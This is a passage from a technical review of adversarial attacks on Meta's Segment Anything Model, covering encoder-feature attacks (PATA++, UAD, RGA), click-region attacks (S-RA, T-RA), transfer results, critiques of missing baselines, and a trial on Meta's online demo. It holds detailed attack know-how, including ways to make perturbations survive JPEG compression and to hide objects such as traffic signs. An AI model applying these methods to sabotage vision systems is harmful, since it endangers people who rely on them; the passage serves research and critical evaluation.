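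If SAM returned only finished masks, the estimate would be much cruder. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, explain that finite differences fail on a classifier that returns only a label, because small steps leave the label unchanged, so the measured slope is zero. They instead measured how far the image had to move in a given direction before the label changed, which varies smoothly. Against ResNet-50, this took between about 71,000 and 237,000 queries per image, with larger budgets giving smaller perturbations. With SAM's masks, a test step of 8 levels would probably give the attacker some signal, mainly from the object's edge.

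The coarse grid does not transfer easily to SAM. Each of its cells covers 7 by 7 pixels on SegGPT's input but would cover 16 by 16 on SAM's, the size of a patch in SAM's encoder, so the perturbation could hardly vary within a patch. Keeping cells of 7 by 7 pixels would take about 64,000 numbers, five times as many, and the attacker would need about five times as many directions for an equally good estimate. Restricting the search to the object's region would help on SAM as it does on SegGPT, especially for small objects.

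The stand-in prompt does not carry over directly to SAM, because a SAM user clicks on the attacked image and supplies no example. The underlying problem remains, since an attack built on one click may fail on another. A query attacker could average the loss over several clicks inside the original mask with little extra work. Attacks that corrupt the output of SAM's encoder do not depend on prompts, but they need access to that output, which a service is unlikely to return. On SAM 2, an attacker might come closer to the original idea by using the model's first mask of a frame as the prompt for later ones.

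Fading can also be a goal of an attack on SAM, where it means emptying the mask. Merging colours has no direct equivalent, because SAM returns a separate mask for each prompt. The closest would be making a click on one person return a mask of two people, which requires a different loss.

The fading attack's success on SegGPT also depended partly on colour. When the examples used different colours from those in the attack, retention for separate objects rose from 0.148 to 0.355. The attack still removed most of each object on average, so it did not rely only on one set of colours.

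## Making SAM's encoder see another image: PATA++ and UAD

SAM's image encoder does not use the prompt, so an attacker with a surrogate model can corrupt the encoder's output without guessing where a user will click. PATA and UAD both do this by moving the output towards what the encoder produces for a different picture. PATA, from 2023, is meant to make SAM return the other picture's masks. UAD, from 2024, uses a distorted copy of the original picture as the target and is meant only to ruin the masks. Both are mainly tested by computing the perturbation on ViT-B, the smallest SAM, and applying it to larger ones.

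### Why an attack on one click fails on others

When Attack-SAM optimised a perturbation for one click, much of the mask at another click remained intact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because SAM draws its mask around the click, so the perturbation mostly damages that area. Their loss function is consistent with this explanation. If the click is on a dog, SAM already treats the pixels of a bicycle beside it as background, with values near −10. Those pixels add almost nothing to the loss, so the attack barely affects the mask SAM would draw for a click on the bicycle.

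Perturbations also transfer poorly between kinds of prompt. In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, Jiahao Lu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore attacked a photograph of a black dog four times, using a click on its body, a click on its paw, a box and the words "the black dog", then tried all four prompts on each attacked image. The perturbations built from clicks and boxes looked like scattered noise and hardly affected segmentation with the text prompt. The one built from text followed the features of the picture and hardly affected segmentation with the box. This is a single example, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

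The obvious remedy is to train on many clicks. Zheng and colleagues tried this with a targeted version of Attack-SAM, in which a click on the attacked image should return the mask that the same click returns on a chosen target image. They trained on up to 100 random clicks and tested on 64 others. With 100 training clicks, the IoU with the target mask was 57.57% on the training clicks and 47.03% on the test clicks.

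Training on more clicks would narrow this gap, but it also lowers the score on the training clicks, because one perturbation has to meet conflicting requirements. Even with unlimited clicks, the score on new clicks could only rise as far as this lowered training score, so it would probably stay below 57.57%.

### PATA: matching the features of another picture

Zheng and colleagues replaced all the clicks with one target, the encoder's output. They call the method the prompt-agnostic target attack (PATA). Let $E(x)$ be the grid of features that the encoder computes for an image $x$, and let $x_t$ be the target picture. PATA minimises the mean squared difference between the two grids:

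$$L_{\text{PATA}}(\delta)=\frac{1}{n}\,\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x_t)\rVert_2^2,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the grid, about a million. If the loss reached zero, the decoder would receive the same input as for the target picture and would return the target's mask for every click and box. A click on the dog might then select a car in the same place in the target picture.

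The attacker runs the encoder once on the target picture and saves the features. PGD then changes the original picture with Attack-SAM's step size and limit of 8/255, but it computes each gradient through the encoder and never uses the decoder.

On 100 images from SA-1B, with ViT-B as both surrogate and victim, PATA reached an IoU to the target mask of 75.71%, compared with 47.03% for the attack trained on 100 clicks. Other measures of the difference between features gave similar results: 74.52% for cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two feature lists, and 75.48% for Huber loss, which gives less weight to large errors. These tests are white-box because the attacker knows the victim's weights, but the attacker does not know the click.

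PATA's objective resembles the one used to train MobileSAM, the lightweight version of SAM. That training taught a small encoder to reproduce the features of a large one while the decoder stayed fixed. PATA instead changes the image and leaves the encoder as it is.

### Feature dominance

Transferring the perturbation to another SAM is much harder, because a feature value that represents the edge of an object in ViT-B may represent something else in ViT-H. Matching the target's features in ViT-B helps against ViT-H only if the perturbation also moves ViT-H's features towards the target's.

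Zheng and colleagues suspected that PATA's perturbations transfer poorly because the patterns they add are too weak. To measure this, they add the attacked picture to an unrelated "competition" picture and check which of the two the encoder's output for the mixture resembles more. With $f_{adv}$, $f_{com}$ and $f_{mix}$ for the features of the attacked picture, the competition picture and the mixture, feature dominance is

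$$\mathrm{fd}=\cos(f_{adv},f_{mix})-\cos(f_{com},f_{mix}).$$

If the mixture has a similarity of 0.5 to the attacked picture and 0.7 to the competition picture, the feature dominance is −0.2, and the competition picture dominates. Before the attack, the average over many competition pictures should be about zero. This average falls as PATA runs, so as the attacked picture's features get closer to the target, they also become easier for another picture's features to dominate.

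PATA+ counters this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{PATA}}+\lambda L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ rewards higher feature dominance and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker needs a supply of other pictures, and comparing the attacked picture with all of them in every round multiplies the computation.

PATA++ uses one new competition picture each round, taken from a random crop of the clean image, so the attacker needs no other pictures. Zheng and colleagues present this as a practical shortcut, but PATA++ also transferred slightly better than PATA+. They changed both the number of competition pictures and their source, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

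### Transfer to the larger SAMs

The table gives the IoU with the target mask at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with every attack computed on ViT-B. Higher values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| PATA | 26.36% | 22.78% |
| PATA with momentum | 22.77% | 20.97% |
| PATA with smoothed gradients | 27.10% | 25.18% |
| PATA+ | 29.46% | 25.91% |
| PATA++ | 30.92% | 26.58% |
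| PATA++ with momentum | 30.51% | 26.18% |
| PATA++ with smoothed gradients | 33.53% | 30.16% |

Momentum and smoothing are standard ways to make attacks on classifiers transfer better. Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the search. Smoothing blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels. Smoothing helped here, but momentum made transfer worse. Zheng and colleagues found in a preliminary check that momentum also lowers feature dominance, which might explain why transfer got worse.

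The weight $\lambda$ of the added term must be chosen carefully. At $\lambda=0.01$, the value used in the table, the term raised the score on ViT-L by 4.6 percentage points. At $\lambda=0.1$, the scores collapsed to 14.24% on ViT-L and 13.33% on ViT-H, evidently because dominant features are of little use if they no longer resemble the target's.

A larger perturbation helped more than any of these refinements. At 16/255, PATA++ reached 41.73% on ViT-L and 35.17% on ViT-H. Both are far below the 75.71% that plain PATA reached at 8/255 using the victim model's weights.

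### How much of the overlap is chance?

The paper gives no score for unattacked images, so these percentages are hard to interpret. Even without an attack, clicking the same point on the original and target pictures returns two masks that usually both contain that point. If one mask covers 5% of the picture and lies entirely inside another that covers 20%, their IoU is already 25%. Photographs also share layouts, such as sky at the top and ground at the bottom, which makes large accidental overlaps common.

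The paper's figures give two rough estimates of the chance level. One is the failed run at $\lambda=0.1$, which gave 14.24% on ViT-L and 13.33% on ViT-H. That run is not a proper baseline, because its perturbation may have shrunk or moved the masks, which would lower the accidental overlap.

The other estimate comes from extrapolating to a perturbation limit of zero, which means no attack. PATA++ scored 22.03% on ViT-L at a limit of 4/255 and 30.92% at 8/255. A straight line through those points gives 13.1% at zero. The same calculation for ViT-H, from 20.07% and 26.58%, gives 13.6%. The true curve may not be straight, but the estimates agree surprisingly well.

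If the chance level is about 14%, PATA++ adds roughly 17 points on ViT-L and 13 on ViT-H, and chance accounts for nearly half of its score on ViT-L and about half on ViT-H. PATA adds about 62 points on ViT-B when it has the model's weights, so the transferred attack achieves between a fifth and a third of the white-box effect.

A high chance level would also make the improvement from PATA to PATA++ larger in relative terms. On ViT-H, the part of the score above 14% would rise from about 9 points to 13, an increase of more than 40%. Running each victim model on the clean and target images with the same clicks would measure the chance level without any attack. The abstract of the 2025 journal version by Zheng and colleagues still describes the black-box attack as successful, which seems to overstate how well it forces a chosen mask on ViT-H.

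### UAD: a distorted copy as the target

Lu and colleagues instead wanted to let artists and photographers protect their pictures from people who would cut objects out of them with one click. The attacker is then the owner of the picture, who does not know which model or prompt someone will use and only needs the mask to be wrong in some way.

A random target picture is not ideal for this because its shapes may resemble those of the original. UAD instead makes a target by distorting the original. It bends and shifts parts of the picture with a flow field, which assigns each pixel a direction and distance to move. A single field changed the structure too little, so UAD optimises several and assembles the target from patches of the results.

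1. Start with an undistorted copy of the picture.
2. Run four PGD steps from the original picture towards the features of the current copy, to test how closely a permitted perturbation could match them.
3. Adjust the flow fields to make the copy less similar in structure to the original, keep the distortion locally smooth, and bring the copy's features closer to what step 2 could reach.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 40 rounds, then fix the distorted copy $\hat I$ as the target.
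5. Run 40 PGD steps on the original picture $I$, pulling its features towards those of $\hat I$ and away from its own.

With $d$ for cosine distance and $r$ for the perturbation, the last step looks for

$$r^\ast=\arg\min_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; d\big(E(\hat I),E(I+r)\big)-d\big(E(I),E(I+r)\big).$$

The paper's pseudo-code leaves out the second distance, so it isn't clear whether the reported results used it.

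Step 2 keeps the distortion to one the attack can approximate. An extreme distortion might produce completely different masks, but it would be useless if no perturbation within the limit could bring the image's features close to those of the distorted image. The test takes a lot of computation. The 40 rounds need about 200 gradient computations on the encoder, in addition to the 40 for the final attack, which are all that PATA needs.

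The victim model's masks can follow the distorted shapes. Lu and colleagues show an image of a marble sculpture, perturbed by up to 12/255 on ViT-B. Given the prompt "Marble", FastSAM selected an area that was background in the original image but contained part of the sculpture in the distorted copy.

### Towards a target or away from the original?

An attacker who only wants to ruin masks may not need a target. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, using the weights of ViT-H. They tested the attack with 589 clicks on objects in 100 ADE20K images and compared SAM's masks with the correct ones. The mIoU fell from 59.86% to 16.71% at a perturbation limit of 1/255, and to 7.33% at 8/255. They used the same attacked version of an image for every click on it.

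Croce and Hein's attack is weaker when SAM uses an optional mode that segments crops of an image separately and combines the results. In this mode, SAM recovered several objects, especially small ones. Any encoder attack probably has the same weakness. Croce and Hein suggest that all parts of the perturbation contribute to the damage, so a crop contains too little of the perturbation. When they optimised it on random crops, it did more damage in this mode and slightly less in the normal one.

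Lu and colleagues found that pushing features away works much less well on a model whose weights the attacker lacks. They compared two older attacks on the first 100 images of SA-1B. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) pushes an image's features away from the original ones, while Activation Attack pulls them towards those of another image. Both attacks changed the features considerably on the surrogate model. On the victim model, Activation Attack still changed them by a similar amount, but TAP hardly changed them.

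They attribute the difference in transfer to what the models learn. In a classifier, moving away from "dog" tends to move the features towards some other class, which may also happen in other classifiers. SAM's features do not encode classes in this way, so a direction that leads away from the original features in ViT-B may have no more effect on ViT-H than ordinary noise. Both models recognise the content of a real picture, so moving towards it changes both in a similar way. The experiment supports the difference in transfer but does not test this explanation.

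Qin, Wang and colleagues later reported a similar result in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025). They used only SAM's public encoder to attack a version of the model adapted to find shadows. Their attack pushed an image's features away from the original and, in one version, also pulled them towards the average features of 40 SA-1B images. The adapted model's balanced error rate rose from 1.0 on clean images to 6.0 without the pull and 11.5 with it. Qin and colleagues explain the benefit differently, as a way to bridge the gap between shadow photographs and SAM's training images.

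### What UAD achieved

Lu and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 SA-1B images with 98,875 annotated masks. For each mask, they tried five random clicks and three box sizes. The table gives the mean IoU between the victim's masks and the annotated ones, with perturbations limited to 8/255, so lower values now mean a stronger attack. ILPD refines TAP. The Attack-SAM row uses a version trained on many clicks.

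| Attack, computed on ViT-B | ViT-B (white-box) | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 68.07% | 77.14% | 78.71% | 38.13% |
| TAP (pushes away) | 63.49% | 75.12% | 77.36% | 37.67% |
| ILPD (pushes away) | 63.21% | 75.17% | 77.52% | 37.84% |
| Activation Attack (pulls) | 61.06% | 70.70% | 72.87% | 32.64% |
| PATA++ (pulls) | 61.54% | 71.02% | 73.16% | 32.85% |
| UAD (pulls) | 51.53% | 66.07% | 68.96% | 28.83% |

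UAD degraded every victim model the most. PATA++ did no better than Activation Attack, which is essentially PATA without the feature-dominance term. Feature dominance may therefore help make another model produce a particular mask without helping to degrade that model's original mask.

This table has no unattacked row either, but an attack should not improve the masks on average, so the clean score on ViT-H must be at least about 78.71%, the score under the weakest attack. *EdgeSAM* (2023) reports clean scores for the original SAM on another 1,000 SA-1B images, 76.5% for a click at the centre of the object and 86.7% for a box. Weighting the click and box scores five to three gives about 80%. On that estimate, UAD lowered ViT-H's score by about 11 points, while the two attacks that push features away lowered it by no more than 3.

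Eleven points gives an artist little protection. Under UAD, 23.42% of ViT-H's masks had an IoU below 50%, so more than three quarters still overlapped the object fairly well. Only 10.23% had an IoU below 10%, compared with 3.51% under Attack-SAM.

Other standard ways to improve transfer did not help much. When Lu and colleagues added momentum to UAD, ViT-H's score rose slightly to 69.62%, consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding for PATA. Randomly resizing the picture during the attack raised it to 71.25%. An ensemble of ViT-B and ViT-L lowered it only to 68.35%, although it reduced FastSAM's score to 27.36%.

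### Is FastSAM easier to attack?

FastSAM has by far the lowest scores in the table. Unlike SAM, it has no large transformer encoder. *Tiny-YOLOSAM* (2025) describes a fast detection-style network that first produces masks for everything in the picture, after which the prompt selects among them. A successful transfer to FastSAM would be strong evidence that UAD does not depend on SAM's architecture.

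Lu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of robustness, since FastSAM's developers trained it on only 2% of SA-1B. But the score was already 38.13% under Attack-SAM, which hardly affected the larger SAMs. FastSAM also does badly without any attack. *Looking Locally* (2025) reports a mean IoU across six datasets of 47.64% for the larger FastSAM and 67.91% for ViT-H.

The difference between UAD and the weakest attack is a fairer measure than the score itself. It is 9.3 points on FastSAM and 9.8 on ViT-H, so the table gives little reason to think that FastSAM is more sensitive to UAD. In relative terms, however, FastSAM loses more, roughly a quarter of its score compared with an eighth for ViT-H.

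### Why were the white-box attacks so weak?

The left-hand column of the UAD table is hard to reconcile with other work. When UAD used ViT-H's weights to attack ViT-H itself, 63.31% of the overlap remained. Croce and Hein attacked the same model with a simpler method under the same limit and reduced the overlap to 7.33%.

The figures for PATA also conflict. Zheng and colleagues report that PATA's masks on ViT-B had an IoU of 75.71% with the target's masks. Lu and colleagues report that the attack they label PATA left an IoU of 61.36% with the original objects. Because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, both results could hold on the same images and prompts only if the original and target masks had a mean IoU of at least 37% with each other. That is far above the chance level of about 14% estimated from the PATA++ results.

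Box prompts probably explain part of the difference. A tight box gives SAM the object's position and size. If SAM simply filled the box, the mask would have an IoU of 79% with a round object, even if the encoder's output were useless. Zheng and colleagues reported scores for clicks and showed boxes only in example pictures. *Robust SAM* lists their attack among those that transfer poorly between types of prompt.

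UAD can do less damage when SAM 3 is prompted with boxes instead of clicks. For *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026), Zhou and colleagues rebuilt UAD as a universal perturbation, using SAM 3's weights and a limit of 10/255. On YouTube videos, it reduced the mIoU with the correct masks from 85.29% to 25.79% for clicks, but only from 88.28% to 50.26% for boxes.

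Boxes cannot account for the whole gap, though. If Lu and colleagues averaged all eight prompts equally and every box mask kept an IoU of 80%, the clicks would still have to average 53% to produce the 63.31% on ViT-H. The remaining gap could come from the many small objects in SA-1B (Croce and Hein measured only objects of at least 900 pixels), from the smaller number of attack steps (40, against Croce and Hein's 100), or from a resizing step that weakened the perturbation before it reached the model.

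If something in the set-up weakened every attack, the transferred scores are probably too high, and UAD may be more dangerous to the larger SAMs than its 11 points suggest. Attack-SAM did far more damage to ViT-H in the transfer test by Shen and colleagues, which makes this more plausible, although that test confined clicks to a known region. Testing UAD and Attack-SAM on the same clicks, with unattacked images as a control, would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks.

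## Hiding an object from any click, and a trial on Meta's online demo

PATA++ and UAD disturb the whole picture. Hiding a single object, such as a traffic sign, is easier because the attacker knows roughly where a user would click. Shen and colleagues at the University of Illinois built an attack for this case in 2024. The attacker draws a rectangle around the object and tries to make SAM fail on any click inside it.

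Qin and colleagues consider the need to specify a region a practical limitation. It does limit an attacker who wants to ruin every mask in a picture, but not one who wants to hide a particular sign and already knows where it is.

### Averaging over a grid of clicks

The Sampling-based Region Attack (S-RA) extends Attack-SAM, which pushes SAM's per-pixel values towards −10 for one click. Ideally, the attacker would average that loss over every possible click in the rectangle, but a rectangle of 341 by 341 pixels has about 116,000 of them. S-RA uses an evenly spaced grid of clicks $P$ instead. If $L_p$ is the Attack-SAM loss for a click at $p$, the attack lowers

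$$L_{\text{S-RA}}(\delta)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}L_p(\delta)$$

with PGD. Each extra click costs only another pass through the small decoder.

Shen and colleagues tested S-RA on the same 200 images and rectangles as Attack-SAM, with one random click per image. With ViT-B as both surrogate and victim, S-RA reduced the mean IoU with the original mask to 1.52% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. At 2/255, the mean IoU was 2.99% with S-RA and 20.56% with Attack-SAM, which targeted the centre of the rectangle. Attacking a sparse grid of points is therefore enough to disrupt the masks for clicks between them.

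Using a grid of clicks makes up for not knowing the prompt, but it hardly helped the attack transfer to a model whose weights the attacker lacks. When the researchers applied the ViT-B perturbations to ViT-H, 40.75% of the overlap remained at 8/255, compared with 43.95% for Attack-SAM.

### Varying the image's frequencies

To improve transfer, Shen and colleagues adapted a method for attacking image classifiers from *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It is based on the idea that different classifiers use similar regions of a photograph but rely on different frequencies. One model might recognise a dog mainly by its broad shape, which low frequencies carry, and another by the texture of its fur, which high frequencies carry. A perturbation that disrupts only the fur texture would fool the second model but not the first.

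Long and colleagues measured how strongly each classifier's loss responded to each cosine wave in the image, and found clear differences between models. Their method imitates a range of models with a single surrogate by altering the image before computing each gradient:

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\mathrm{iDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\eta)\odot M\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, DCT is the discrete cosine transform, and iDCT turns the waves back into an image. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each wave's strength by its own random factor from $M$, drawn between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, one wave might become 7% stronger and the next 4% weaker. The picture still shows the same dog, but a perturbation that depends on one exact balance of frequencies stops working.

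On 1,000 photographs, an attack computed this way on the classifier Inception-v3 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 58.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attack with momentum. When Long and colleagues applied the random changes directly to the pixels, without the cosine transform, the attack worked less well on every surrogate. On Inception-v3, the average success rate fell by 15 percentage points.

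The Transferable Region Attack (T-RA) combines this transformation with S-RA's grid.

1. Make several altered copies of the clean image, each with its own noise and random factors.
2. Add the current perturbation to every copy.
3. For each copy, compute the S-RA loss on the surrogate and find the direction in which each colour value should move.
4. Average these directions over the copies and move each colour value accordingly.
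5. Keep the attacked image within the perturbation limit and return to step 1.

Suppose 15 of 20 copies indicate that a pixel should be brighter and 5 indicate that it should be darker. The average is (15 − 5)/20, so the pixel becomes brighter by half a step. A pixel moves a full step if all the copies give the same direction and doesn't change if they are evenly split. Long and colleagues instead average the gradients first and then move every value by a full step. They also transform the image with the perturbation already in it, whereas T-RA adds the perturbation after the transformation, which leaves the perturbation unaltered.

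### Results on the larger SAMs

The table gives the mean IoU with the original mask. Shen and colleagues computed all the perturbations on ViT-B.

| Attack and victim | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-RA on ViT-B (white-box) | 2.99% | 1.75% | 1.52% | 1.27% |
| S-RA on ViT-H | 46.32% | 43.32% | 40.75% | 31.64% |
| T-RA on ViT-H, ρ = 0.1 | 45.01% | 17.70% | 9.34% | 11.43% |
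| T-RA on ViT-H, ρ = 0.3 | 54.91% | 31.15% | 9.84% | 10.16% |

At 8/255, T-RA cut the remaining overlap on ViT-H from 40.75% to 9.34% and left 4.40% on ViT-L. The white-box attack on ViT-B was still stronger, but T-RA came much closer to matching it than SimBA did in the Warsaw study. That query attack left 67% of the overlap on the largest SAM and visibly damaged the photographs.

Shen and colleagues did not include a random-noise control, but S-RA partly serves as one, since it had the same limit and did much less damage. Jankowski and colleagues found that SAM segmented people well in photographs with a lot of random noise, at least when prompted with a box. The low scores on ViT-H are therefore very unlikely to come from noise alone.

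The results do not show that the attack works for every click. Both the loss and the test average over clicks, so a mean of 9.34% could come from about one click in eleven returning the original mask intact and the others returning nothing. A user who gets a bad mask will probably click again elsewhere on the object. To measure protection against repeated clicks, the test would need to use many clicks per image and report the best mask.

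The rectangles in the test were also all the same size, regardless of what the picture showed. Some random clicks may have landed on sky or road, so the score measures damage to any mask SAM drew there, not only to masks of objects that someone might want to hide. In one picture in the paper, SAM still segments objects outside the rectangle correctly, but the loss does nothing to preserve those masks, and the paper does not measure how often they stay correct.

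A denser grid made T-RA somewhat stronger. It left 12.69% of the overlap on average with clicks 80 pixels apart, and 8.97% with clicks 50 pixels apart. If these distances are measured at SAM's input size, the rectangle would hold four clicks per row at the wider spacing and six or seven at the narrower one.

### How much do the frequencies matter?

In attacks on ViT-H at a limit of 4/255, Shen and colleagues varied $\rho$, which sets how much the strength of each wave can change. S-RA had left 43.32% under the same limit.

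| ρ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU to original mask | 19.32% | 18.31% | 17.70% | 22.98% | 30.51% |

They chose 0.1 because it gave the lowest score. The more surprising result is the one for 0.01, because at that setting the frequencies barely change. A factor drawn evenly between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$ differs from 1 by about $\rho/\sqrt{3}$, and the cosine transform preserves the total of the squared values. In a picture whose colour values are typically around 130, the scaling therefore changes each value by about

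$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{3}}\times 130\approx 0.75\ \text{levels},$$

compared with 7.5 levels for $\rho=0.1$ and 22.5 for $\rho=0.3$.

T-RA improved on S-RA by 24 percentage points even when it barely changed the frequencies, and raising $\rho$ to 0.1 added only 1.6 points. Most of the improvement on SAM therefore seems to come from something other than the frequency scaling, probably the random noise $\eta$ or the averaging over several copies. The paper does not report the strength of the noise or a run without it. Long and colleagues found that both the noise and the scaling helped against classifiers, using noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels and a $\rho$ of 0.5.

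A later attack gives more evidence that varying the image during the attack helps, even without changing the image's frequencies. *Region-guided attack on the segment anything model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2025) describes an encoder attack called RGA. Like UAD, it pulls the encoder's output towards a target image and away from the original. The target is a map of coloured patches built from SAM's masks, with large regions cut into squares and small regions enlarged.

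Liu and colleagues tested RGA on the 1,000 images that Lu and colleagues had used for UAD, and compared the masks with the annotated ones. At 8/255, a version computed on ViT-B without geometric changes left ViT-H with an mIoU of 73.89%. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture in each step lowered this to 38.11%, and averaging over several scaled copies lowered it to 31.15%. The map of patches mattered much less, since the same attack without it left the mIoU at 33.22%.

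This conflicts with the UAD experiments, in which random resizing made transfer slightly worse. The benefit may depend on the target. UAD pulls each part of the image towards a distorted version of the same part, and moving the image around could disturb this match.

Liu and colleagues also report the clean-image scores that the UAD paper lacked. ViT-H scored 85.97%, so UAD lowered its score by 17 points. The earlier estimate of 11 points relied on clean scores from other images.

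### Transfer to other versions of SAM

Shen and colleagues next tested T-RA on eight models from other groups, still computing the attack on ViT-B. HQ-SAM keeps SAM's trained weights and adds a small component that sharpens the masks. MobileSAM and EfficientSAM replace the large encoder with much smaller ones, and FastSAM has a different design altogether. The letters give each model's size, and the scores are again the mean IoU with the original mask.

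| Victim | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM H | 71.01% | 42.11% | 29.50% | 37.10% |
| HQ-SAM L | 69.25% | 36.25% | 22.60% | 31.47% |
| HQ-SAM B | 51.58% | 21.48% | 2.61% | 0.01% |
| MobileSAM | 72.92% | 52.65% | 57.01% | 58.40% |
| FastSAM X | 67.51% | 60.15% | 55.38% | 37.78% |
| FastSAM S | 40.06% | 35.14% | 25.74% | 21.42% |
| EfficientSAM Ti | 8.06% | 7.92% | 7.75% | 7.13% |
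| EfficientSAM S | 11.80% | 11.50% | 11.62% | 11.38% |

HQ-SAM B uses the same encoder as the surrogate, ViT-B, so the attack on it is close to white-box. This explains why its masks disappeared almost completely at the larger limits. HQ-SAM L and H use the encoders of the larger SAMs, and more of their masks remained.

MobileSAM resisted best at 8/255 and 16/255. Its encoder learned to reproduce the features of ViT-H, yet it kept 57.01% of the overlap at 8/255, compared with 9.34% for ViT-H. Evidently, two encoders can produce similar features on ordinary pictures and still react differently to the same perturbation. But MobileSAM does not resist all transfer attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RGA lowered its score against the annotated masks from 70.67% to 30.99%. FastSAM's score fell by a similar amount, from 42.43% to 5.32%.

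S-RA was also less effective against SAM 2 than against the original SAM. *Vanish into Thin Air* reports a white-box test on the smallest SAM 2 at 8/255, using still frames from three video collections. After S-RA, the masks produced by clicks had an mIoU of 35% to 53% with the correct masks, compared with an average above 76% across the clean test sets. The researchers optimised every attack on random prompts and tested it on different ones, so S-RA may not have had the marked rectangle it was designed for.

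### When a larger perturbation works less well

T-RA left more of the mask at a perturbation limit of 16/255 than at 8/255 on ViT-H, HQ-SAM L, HQ-SAM H and MobileSAM. This can happen because T-RA searches for the perturbation that does the most damage on ViT-B, which may not be the one that does the most damage on other models. An attack that always found the most damaging perturbation for the target model could not get weaker at the higher limit, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

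On HQ-SAM B, which shares the surrogate's encoder, the overlap kept falling, from 2.61% to 0.01%, but on HQ-SAM L and H it rose by 8 to 9 points. This may be because the attack, with more room to change the image, exploits quirks that only the surrogate has. *Unsegment Anything* (2024) describes the same tendency in UAD, and Liu and colleagues warn that too many attack steps can have a similar effect.

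Shen and colleagues suggest that HQ-SAM follows the same pattern as the original SAM because the two have similar architectures. That explains why the models behave alike, but not why the pattern occurs. The rise on ViT-H, from 9.34% to 11.43%, could also be due to chance, since the test used one click on each of 200 images. The larger rises on HQ-SAM are harder to attribute to chance.

The results at 2/255 are also odd. T-RA did little better than S-RA on ViT-H, and HQ-SAM B kept half of its overlap even though S-RA had almost eliminated the masks of ViT-B at that limit. A possible reason is that the paper's pseudo-code applies the limit to the finished image but not to the perturbation carried into the next step. If the real program did the same, T-RA would have optimised a larger perturbation and then cut it down to 2 levels, losing much of the effect. The pseudo-code appears to contain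 at least one mistake, since it moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, so the program may differ from it here too.

### Did the attack work on EfficientSAM?

The two EfficientSAM models have the lowest scores in most of the table, but their scores barely change with the size of the perturbation. EfficientSAM S went from 11.80% at 2/255 to 11.38% at 16/255. The scores of all the models other than EfficientSAM varied by at least 18 percentage points over the same range.

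An unperturbed image should score 100%, because its mask is identical to the original. If the attack caused the low scores, a change of 2 levels must have removed almost nine tenths of the overlap, and changes eight times as large must have removed hardly any more. That would be surprising for a perturbation that left half the overlap on a model with the same encoder as the surrogate.

EfficientSAM might instead be so sensitive that any faint change ruins its masks. In that case, random noise of 2 levels would do as much damage as T-RA, and the result would be due to a fragile model rather than a successful transfer. The test might also be faulty. If the program passed the click to EfficientSAM at the wrong position, or compared its masks with those of a different model, the score would be about 12% even without an attack. Shen and colleagues report neither a random-noise control nor EfficientSAM's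 score on unattacked images, so we cannot tell from their table which explanation is correct.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that EfficientSAM is unlikely to be extremely sensitive to small changes. It scored 77.96% against the annotated masks on clean images. Attack-SAM perturbations of up to 8 levels, transferred from ViT-B, lowered this only to 73.55%, and even RGA left it at 42.63%. If any change of 2 levels could break the model, it should have scored much lower. A fault in the test seems more likely than a uniquely successful attack, but running the clean images through the original test program would settle the question.

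### The trial on Meta's demo

Shen and colleagues also tried T-RA on Meta's public SAM demo, a website where anyone can upload an image, click on it and see the mask. They could not inspect the site's model or how the site preprocessed images. The web interface made a large test impractical, so they hand-picked a few images, attacked them on a local copy of ViT-B at 8/255, uploaded them to their own account and judged the resulting masks by eye. They deleted the images straight afterwards.

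Some of the attacks worked on the demo, and the paper shows examples. But the demo was harder to attack than the models in the laboratory, and some clicks inside the rectangle did not trigger the attack. The paper does not report the number of images or a success rate.

Shen and colleagues suggest that online services may use countermeasures or process images before segmenting them. Ordinary processing could be enough, since many websites shrink uploaded pictures or compress them as JPEG files. This discards fine detail and can erase part of a faint perturbation, even when it isn't meant as a defence.

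Liu and colleagues measured how much JPEG compression can weaken an attack. Without compression, RGA lowered ViT-H's score from 85.97% to 30.98%. With compression, it lowered the score only from 71.37% to 64.17%. The compression seems to have been heavy, since it also reduced the score on clean images by almost 15 points. An attacker who expects compression can include an approximation of it when computing the gradients, which brought the score down to 40.45%.

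The demo's apparent resistance may have an ordinary explanation, however. T-RA's 9.34% on ViT-H is an average, so the attack may have failed on some clicks in the laboratory too, and the demo may have shown a different one of SAM's three candidate masks. Shen and colleagues do not report testing the same clicks on the same images with a local copy of ViT-H, a comparison that would show whether the demo was harder to fool. The choice of images adds uncertainty, particularly if they picked ones on which the attack had already worked locally.

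The trial shows that a perturbation computed entirely on the smallest public SAM can still spoil masks after the image is uploaded to a real service, even if the attacker has never queried that service. It cannot show how often this happens, whether Meta had defences in place, or how other services would respond. Meta has since released newer models, so a trial from 2024 is weak evidence about its current services.

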